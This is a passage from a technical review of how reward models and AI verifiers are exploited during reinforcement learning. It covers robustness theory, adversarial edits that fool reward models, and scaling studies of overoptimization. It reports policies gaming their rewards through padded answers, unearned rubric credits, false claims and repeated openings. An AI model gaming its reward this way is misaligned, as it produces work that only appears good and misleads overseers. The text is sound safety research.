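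A policy also needs exploits that work on many prompts, because it uses the same parameters for all of them, whereas an attacker can tailor a new input to each case. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. It optimized token sequences to raise the rewards for eight solutions to competition problems. The sequences found against a 7-billion-parameter model earned high rewards on those solutions, but the gains did not carry over to eight solutions to new problems, so a policy would have had little use for them.

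A policy can make many attempts to exploit a reward model during training. Zhang and colleagues scored 512 outputs at every training step, so a run of 1,000 steps at that rate would score about half a million. Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever, a model that scores passages for relevance to a query, to resist simple text edits. A search over at most about 8,000 candidates per passage fooled it 9% of the time, compared with 78% for a search over at most about 130,000. A reward model that withstands a short test may therefore still fail in a long training run.

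### Smoothness and the number of parameters

Small changes can fool a model only if its output changes quickly somewhere. The Lipschitz constant measures the fastest such change:

Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of different inputs.

If a reward model has a Lipschitz constant of 2, moving an input by a distance of 0.1 can change its score by at most 0.2.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with too few parameters cannot both fit noisy data closely and have a small Lipschitz constant. Take n training points in d dimensions, with labels between −1 and 1, and a model with p parameters. If the model fits the data below the noise level, then, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far below,

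Lip(f) is at least about √(nd/p).

The theorem has three conditions. The model's output must depend smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters must be bounded in size. The labels must contain noise that the inputs can't predict. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional normal distributions and uniform distributions on a sphere have this property.

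The core of the proof assumes that the labels are random, +1 or −1, and that f is one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, f can't be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. The rarer of the two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²), so the chance that f fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For N such functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times that bound. A class with p bounded parameters behaves roughly like a finite class with log N = p, so a fit is very unlikely unless L² is at least about nd/p.

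If n = 100,000 and d = 1,000, then nd is 100 million, and the bound is √100 = 10 with one million parameters and 1 with 100 million. Typical inputs in this setting lie about 1.4 apart, so a constant of 10 means that the score can cover its whole range between two inputs that are close together.

Only the ratio between these two figures deserves much trust. Peter (2026) works out explicit constants in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* and multiplies the square root by at most 1/512, so the guaranteed bound for one million parameters is below 0.02. A hundred times as many parameters still lowers the bound tenfold.

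The law implies that a small model which fits the noise must be rough somewhere, but a large model can be just as rough. Peter cites work on random features models, which in the settings studied stay non-robust no matter how many parameters they have.

The bound doesn't limit the smoothness of a small model that doesn't fit the noise in its training data. In the extreme case, a model that gives every input the same score has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Suppose people favor the better of two responses 75% of the time, and code each verdict as +1 or −1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its average squared error is 0.75. A model that stops at this error has learned all there is to learn, and the bound applies only if training error falls well below it, because the model has then started to memorize accidental verdicts. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could avoid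 the need for a large model. Tamber and colleagues found that a single pass through the data worked best for their reward models, which leaves little opportunity to memorize.

Having few parameters rarely prevents memorization by itself. Peter shows that fitting n labels to ε below the noise level takes roughly nε² parameters. For n = 100,000 and ε = 0.5, that is about 25,000, and even the 3-million-parameter reward model of Gao and colleagues has far more. Bubeck and Sellke prove that training a large model first and then a small one to imitate it improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor, provided the small model still fits the noise.

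It is uncertain how the theorem applies to text, because nobody has shown that the internal representations of language satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that condition, but its bound loses the factor of d and falls from 10 to about 0.3 in the example. The theorem also assumes a limit on parameter size. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves a version without that limit for two-layer networks. Reward models have many more layers, and Bubeck and Sellke show that some such limit is necessary for networks with three or more layers.

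### Robustness can need more data

More parameters don't help if there is too little data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a classifier that has to distinguish two clouds of points, centered on the vectors θ and −θ. Each of the d coordinates has a mean of magnitude about 1 and noise of about d^(1/4), so one coordinate is very weak evidence of which cloud a point belongs to. But a linear classifier that uses a single labeled example as its weights can reach 99% accuracy, because it combines the evidence from all d coordinates.

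An attacker's changes also add up. Suppose the attacker shifts every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise of size about d^(1/4), so the shifts move the classifier's output by about ε·d·d^(1/4). The margin for a typical point is about d, so the attack succeeds once ε exceeds roughly d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the classifier withstands the attack once n reaches about ε²√d.

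Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer examples, apart from a logarithmic factor. If d grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000, ordinary accuracy still requires one example, but robust accuracy requires about ten times as many as before. The proof covers every kind of model, so a larger reward model can't make up for missing data in such a case.

Choosing a suitable form of model can remove the need for extra training examples. In a second case, every input coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs no more than it does for ordinary accuracy, because rounding erases small shifts.

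Schmidt and colleagues saw the same gap in practice. A network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images could fit its training set completely, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, against about 87% of unaltered ones. The benefits of data and capacity also depend on each other. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), a study of image classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, extra data eventually helped less when the model stayed the same size.

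### Early experiments on images

The classic evidence that capacity helps comes from Mądry and colleagues. They started with a tiny digit classifier, whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, and repeatedly doubled its size. With ordinary training, larger networks were more accurate and also more robust to one-step attacks. To resist stronger attacks, the networks needed adversarial training, which chooses the parameters θ to minimize

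E[max over allowed changes δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)].

Each training step first searches for the change δ to input x that most increases the model's loss on the correct label y, then adjusts the model to predict y for the altered input.

Capacity mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A straight line may be enough to separate two sets of points, but separating the neighborhoods around those points can take a much more complicated boundary. Larger networks had lower loss on attacked images. The smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training, but after adversarial training they gave the same answer for every image. A tiny reward model trained to resist every attack might likewise become useless by giving every response the same score.

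Bubeck and Sellke compared these results with their law. By their reading, accuracy on attacked digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the 60,000 training images really vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, as they guess, the law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. They call the comparison highly speculative.

Later results on images are less consistent. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but did not resist a stronger, optimization-based attack. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compared different architectures and found that networks of 1.5 and 30 megabytes were about as vulnerable to attack as one of 513 megabytes.

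*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. However, that average covers random noise, masks and image corruptions, which were not optimized against the model being tested, so it is better evidence about unusual inputs than about inputs selected by a search.

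Large models can still be fooled by adversarial inputs, even after adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Models classify nearly all of the unaltered images correctly. Based on the trend across model and dataset sizes, they predict that accuracy on attacked images will improve slowly and plateau near 90%.

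### Language models: size alone

The broadest study of language models is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI. They turned models from two families into classifiers: Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The attacks appended a short string to the text, and an attack succeeded if the model then misclassified an example it had previously classified correctly.

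Without training against attacks, larger models resisted them better on some tasks but not on others. On movie reviews, a gradient-based attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, the attack became more successful as models grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Size made no difference on a task that involved picking the longer of two words.

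Two of the tasks used human preference data, so they are the closest to reward modeling. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed somewhat more robust when judging which response was less harmful, but not clearly more robust when judging which was more helpful.

Howe and colleagues also found that larger models always took more computation to attack, partly because each query to a larger model uses more. That protects a public system but not a reward model being used to train a policy, because there the developer supplies the computation for the queries. The relevant measure in training is the number of queries an exploit takes. Larger Pythia models took more attack steps than small ones, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

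In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found that larger chat models resisted gradient-based attacks better, but attacks that needed little compute still succeeded at least 94% of the time on models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### Language models: size with adversarial training

Adversarial training had a much larger effect than size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained it on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

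Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to become as robust as smaller ones. A large model that began with an advantage kept it but did not increase it, and small models improved in proportion.

Size helped most when the attack changed after training. The models had trained against attacks that placed a string at the end of the text. When the attack instead placed its string 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no size was reliably robust.

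For any given model size, doubling both attackers' and defenders' computation favored the attackers. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage if the trend continues.

### From classifiers to reward models

A reward model needs more than resistance to small changes in its input. A classifier attack starts from an input that the model gets right and alters it without changing the correct answer, whereas a policy can write an entirely different response. A smooth reward model can prevent sudden jumps in score between similar responses, but its scores can still be wrong across a wide range of responses. In the earlier example of answer length, the linear reward had a small Lipschitz constant and still led the policy to write answers that were far too long.

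Even against small edits, larger reward models are not consistently more robust than smaller ones. Tamber and colleagues tested three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, all trained on 26 million preference pairs. In the first three attacks below, they edited a rejected response until it outscored the preferred one. In the last attack, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and counted any increase in its score as a success.

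| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Plausible word swaps | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Inserted sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the hardest to fool by editing, and the largest model was the easiest to fool with an inserted sentence. With one model per size and 100 prompts, the mid-sized model's greater resistance to editing may be due to chance. The test also used only prompts on which every model ranked the original responses correctly, so it leaves out any advantage larger models have in ordinary accuracy. During training, a policy also benefits from the reward model's ordinary mistakes.

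*HARVE* (2026) compared eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one good and one written to exploit a known weakness. The models preferred the good response between 68% and 84% of the time, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of weakness. The models come from different families and were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that other differences can outweigh it.

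Adversarial training has a closer counterpart in reward modeling. A developer can collect responses that a policy has learned to use to exploit the reward model, have people score them, and retrain the reward model on the results, much as Howe and colleagues did in each round. If their results carry over, a larger reward model should need fewer rounds and cope better with slight variations on a known exploit. Their test with strings at the beginning of the text suggests that an unfamiliar exploit could still fool it.

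## Experiments that vary the size of the reward model

The most direct way to test whether size matters is to train policies against reward models of different sizes and check how good the outputs really are. This is expensive with human judges, who would have to rate outputs from many stages of every training run. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by using a large reward model instead of human judges, and several later studies use the same design.

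### A gold model in place of people

Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and they defined its score as the true score. They sampled pairs of responses from a policy and labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, 90,000 for training the proxies and 10,000 for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They excluded two smaller proxies that performed close to chance. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in all of these runs, and every model had the GPT-3 architecture.

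They optimized the policy against each proxy with best-of-n and, separately, with reinforcement learning, recording the proxy and gold scores throughout. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The top answer out of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The top answer out of 30,000, about a pothole, scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. Results for single prompts are erratic, and a clear trend appears only in averages over many prompts.

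### Two laws for the gold score

Gao and colleagues describe the averages with two formulas. Both use d = √KL as the measure of how far the policy has moved. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so d grows in proportion to the change itself. With R for the gold score, the formulas are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficient a describes how quickly optimization improves the outputs at first, and b describes how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives tested were worse at fitting the data or extrapolating.

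They chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6. The formula then accurately predicted the gold scores from new best-of-n runs up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at

d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b).

(The caption of one of their charts gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

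d = exp(a/b − 1), where R = b·exp(a/b − 1).

Past the peak, the gold score falls. It returns to the starting policy's level at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

The numbers below are illustrative, with a = 1 throughout. For each method, b is one fifth lower in the second row.

| Method | b | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
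|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 70 | 2.68 |

The lower b moves the best-of-n peak from about 150 draws to about 1,400. In reinforcement learning, b appears in an exponent, so the same reduction more than triples the KL at the peak and raises the gold score there by half.

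### What changed with size

As the proxies got larger, b fell smoothly for both methods, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. In best-of-n, a changed smoothly too. In reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for every size, so b accounted for the whole effect of size. Larger reward models therefore had later and higher peaks. Gao and colleagues interpreted the fall in b as a gain in robustness on outputs unlike the training data. They saw no comparable effect from the size of the policy, though they tried only two sizes.

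In the reinforcement learning formula, log d is zero at d = 1, so the gold score is a, whatever the value of b. If a is the same for all sizes, small and large reward models should do about equally well under light optimization and differ more as optimization continues. With the illustrative values from the table, the gold scores at a KL of 4 are 1.45 for the larger b and 1.56 for the smaller. At a KL of 64, they are 1.35 and 2.68. A developer who plans a short training run may therefore have little to gain from a larger reward model.

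A larger reward model delays the drop in the gold score, but enough optimization will still lower the score as long as b is above zero.

These runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at any given KL stayed the same, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

### Data, and reward models of equal loss

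They also kept the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, although the trends in a and b were less regular than when the proxy's size varied.

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues tested every combination of reward model size and amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. With more data than that, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need much less data to start improving, which surprised the researchers because it contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

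The threshold depends on how many different comparisons a reward model is trained on, and extra training steps don't make up for too few comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same number of steps as four passes through 2,000, brought it to 0.655 and gave clearly better gold scores.

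These runs led to the hypothesis that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of how they reached that loss. If so, size matters only through its effect on accuracy. A small reward model trained on plenty of data would be as safe as a large one trained on less if their losses matched, and a developer could check this on held-out comparisons.

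Gao and colleagues call their evidence for this weak. They compared validation loss with the gold score at only one level of optimization, best-of-1,000, and reinforcement learning optimizes much further. Two reward models with the same loss can also make different mistakes. Proxies that share an architecture and a source of labels probably make similar mistakes, so their losses may be more comparable than those of unrelated reward models.

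Retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs can help too. If a and b stay constant and the total distance d is divided equally among k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The gain over a single round is b·d·log k, which grows with b, so at a given distance, small reward models should benefit most from retraining. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulations with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round as the reward models better approximated the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

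### Weaknesses of the design

Every proxy in the 2022 experiments had the same architecture as the gold model, which defined the true reward, but was smaller. Larger proxies had more capacity and were also more like the gold model, and the experiments can't separate these two effects. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model standing in for human judgment. A larger reward model may not approach real human judgment as steadily as it approaches a slightly larger model with the same architecture. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer to real training.

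In this design, the gold model's scores count as the truth even when they are wrong. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate confident answers, a policy that learns to sound confident appears to improve. Human feedback can have the same problem. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. Their laws cover the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

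The labels also had no noise, because the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as better, whereas human labelers often disagree. A larger reward model might make better use of noisy labels than a small one, or it might memorize more of the noise, and these runs don't show which.

Finally, the policies were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws may break down for more capable policies. Policies in 2026 are far more capable than a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, so the direction of the trend is more reliable today than the exact curves.

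### An earlier test with human comparisons

A few months before that study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested reward models, which it calls preference models, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate set of reward models on each. They then optimized policies against a reward model from the first half and scored the outputs with reward models from the second. If a policy exploits a quirk that only the first reward model has, the second should not reward it.

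The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second reward model's score was lower. In one set of runs, policies of all sizes trained against the 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Policies trained against the smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest reward model from the second half.

Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust, but they did not consider the experiments conclusive, because reward models from the two halves may share mistakes. This concern is most serious for the comparison between sizes, because the reward model that judged the outcome had the same size and design as the one that appeared most robust. Small policies were also at a disadvantage because nearly all of the training comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small policies'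 outputs were unlike those that the reward models were trained on.

Their other main evidence is that larger reward models from the second half separated good policies from weak ones more sharply. But a reward model can do this and still give high scores to outputs written to exploit it.

They also measured how accuracy depends on size and data. For comparisons about helpfulness, with P parameters and D comparisons, they found roughly

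accuracy = 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015·log(D/80,000).

By this formula, doubling the data improves accuracy as much as multiplying the parameters by about 4.4. If reward models of equal accuracy are equally robust, training on more comparisons can substitute for a considerable increase in model size. However, the formula does not hold for every dataset. On a set of comparisons between summaries, results changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fit them.

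### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence that size helps comes from *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models. The developers trained Qwen2.5 reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same 82,000 preference pairs. They then used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. They had no gold model and judged the policies by public benchmarks.

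The largest reward model produced the best policy on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts. Arena-Hard also has a style-controlled score, meant to separate substance from style. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the two scores differed substantially because the policy was raising its reward by writing longer answers, as the training curves showed. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable. The policy trained with it also scored about 3 percentage points higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition where answers are either right or wrong. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed scores by less than one point.

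Training against the smallest reward model was also fragile, and in one set of runs it collapsed after about 350 steps. The developers extended training to 950 steps by changing how they averaged the loss and squeezing rewards into the range from −1 to 1. With the largest reward model, training was stable without these changes.

These results avoid the main weakness of the gold-model design, because the standard did not come from a larger version of the reward model. They don't show whether size helps beyond improving accuracy, because the largest model was also more accurate than the smallest. It scored 95.2% on the accuracy benchmark RewardBench, compared with 92.0% for the smallest, so it made about 40% fewer errors. However, the developers found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy, and they suspect that at this level of accuracy, differences in vulnerability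 to reward hacking matter more.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also used the gold-model design, with AI judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and creative writing as the task. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on Reddit stories. All models came from the Qwen3 family. Some judges gave only a verdict on which of two stories was better, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

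With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the largest verdict-only judge gave the best results, so extra size still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy. The policy's peak Elo rating, a measure also used in chess, was 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion one and 1,719 with a 14-billion one. The gap between the first and last means the gold model would prefer the better policy's stories about 79% of the time. Among judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one (1,507 against 1,451). Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

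The same experiments suggest that equally accurate judges are not necessarily equally robust. At every size, the judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Similarly, within a single judge's training, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

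This is not a clean refutation, because the two kinds of judge were trained differently and the gold model was itself a verdict-only judge, which may have favored policies trained by verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained by verdict-only judges won 42, too close to half to show which policies were better.

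A gold model can also miss something important. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only run had the same opening line, yet the gold model still rated that run highly. Human readers would presumably have objected to the repetition, so some of the measured improvement may be exploitation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, removed one of the original study's weaknesses by using gold and proxy models from different families. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The paper mainly studied the amount of data, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each M, it ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score.

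They start from a simple theoretical model in which the true scores of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a share p of these suits any given prompt. The comparisons therefore inform the choice among at most about 2pM candidates, and the best of N normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A policy with a KL of at most K also can't gain more than σ√(2K). Together these give

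gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

If p and σ are both 1, the limit set by the data rises from 3.8 with 600 comparisons to 5.2 with 300,000, an increase of only 37% for 500 times as much data.

The experiments matched this slow growth. A curve in √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score for the two smaller proxies and 97% for the largest. The curve still fit, though less closely, when enough noise was added to the labels to change a third of them. The formula does not include the reward model's capacity, but capacity may still matter. The theoretical model assumes that comparisons carry no information about responses outside the dataset, so a larger reward model has nothing to generalize from. The experiments show that the curve has the same shape for all three proxy sizes, but not how much higher it lies for the larger ones.

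Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one when trained this way. Because the same network is both the policy and the objective, the result can't separate the effect of a larger policy from that of a larger objective.

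### Why comparisons across families say little about size

All of these experiments compare reward models of different sizes within one family. Comparisons of publicly available reward models usually can't do this, and their results look much less orderly. One example is the comparison on RewardHackBench, the set of paired responses from *HARVE*.

In each of its 1,203 pairs, the bad answer contains a specific flaw, such as a made-up authority or a missing step in the reasoning. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys prepared the genuine answers for these pairs, and an AI model rewrote them to add the flaw, keeping length and structure nearly the same. A reward model therefore can't succeed by preferring the longer or shorter answer. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the genuine answer on the 967 test pairs.

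| Reward model | Parameters | Genuine answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 billion | 70.0% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 billion | 71.8% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20 billion | 79.9% |

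Two smaller models have higher average scores than the largest one, and one of the two has only 3 billion parameters. But scores also vary widely between models of the same size. The two 8-billion-parameter models, both built on Llama 3 models, differ by 12 points, and the two 3-billion-parameter models, both built on Llama 3.2, differ by 9. Differences this large can easily hide an effect of size. Parameter count is also an imprecise measure of capability, because models of the same size may have been trained on very different amounts of text.

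The InternLM2 models are the only two from the same series and base family, and the larger one scored 10 points higher overall. But it did worse than the smaller one on two of the benchmark's three kinds of false authority. On one of those, it preferred the genuine answer only 79% of the time, compared with 96% for the smaller model.

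## Weaker and stronger AI judges in reinforcement learning

Instead of training a reward model, developers often prompt an existing language model to act as the judge. This makes it easy to swap one judge for another without changing the rest of the training run. But it is often hard to tell whether the judge's size explains the results, because companies don't disclose the sizes of many commercial models and some judges reason for longer than others before giving a verdict.

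### Two verifiers applying the same rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a less accurate AI judge with a more accurate one on medical and science questions. The rewards came from rubrics, which list weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer names two symptoms that call for a doctor. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the share of the total weight it marks as met. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the judge marks the first and last as met, the reward is 0.7.

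The four main runs all trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with identical settings. In each field, medicine and science, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and the other used GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

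OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o-mini, so these runs can't show an effect of parameter count. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested other verifiers, whose size did not reliably predict their accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B, with about a sixth of the parameters of GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 90% to 91% of criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62% and 68%, mostly because it marked criteria as met when they were not.

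To track exploitation, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training iterations apart. A criterion is newly credited if the verifier credits it at one checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The new credit is incorrect if all three panel models reject it. They define

exploitation rate = weight of incorrect new credits / weight of all new credits.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
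| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

The rise in incorrect credits under GPT-4o-mini is better evidence of learned exploitation than their level. New credits tend to go to borderline answers, and a verifier with inconsistent verdicts would credit some of these incorrectly even if the policy learned nothing. Some of the credits counted against GPT-OSS-120B may be the panel's mistakes. In a separate test against human experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 on a 100-point scale, the same as the individual panel models, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. The two verifiers were about five points apart on fixed answers, but by the end of training, exploitation was roughly three times as high under GPT-4o-mini. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures could change on a repeat.

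HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, served as an independent check. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved until about step 350 and then plateaued.

An AI model then explained each of 53,447 cases in which a verifier had wrongly given credit, and the researchers sorted the explanations into three groups. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, such as naming one symptom when the rubric asked for two. In 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer never stated. In 29%, it accepted a related claim, or just a discussion of the right topic, in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B,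 but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The more accurate verifier seems to have had the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

A developer with only a weak verifier may still be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked.

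### What a better verifier cannot repair

Even a verifier that applies a rubric correctly rewards only what the rubric contains. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct, 1.10 points less relevant and 2.91 points less concise.

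About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% rewarded verified correctness or the absence of something undesirable. Listing every way an answer could be false, padded or off topic is much harder than listing what a good answer should contain. Suppose a policy adds ten claims to an answer, of which six match criteria and four are false. A perfect verifier credits the six, and the four false claims don't lower the reward if no criterion mentions them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis of omitted attributes describes the same problem, and a more accurate verifier doesn't supply the missing attributes.

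Judged without the rubric, overall quality fell less with the better verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, than with GPT-4o-mini. In medicine it fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26, and in science by 0.31 rather than 1.65. These figures may be somewhat harsh on long answers, because the panel was told to score conciseness and count false claims. HealthBench may be too generous to them, since 76% of its weight is on criteria that reward including something.

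### A frozen judge and an improving policy

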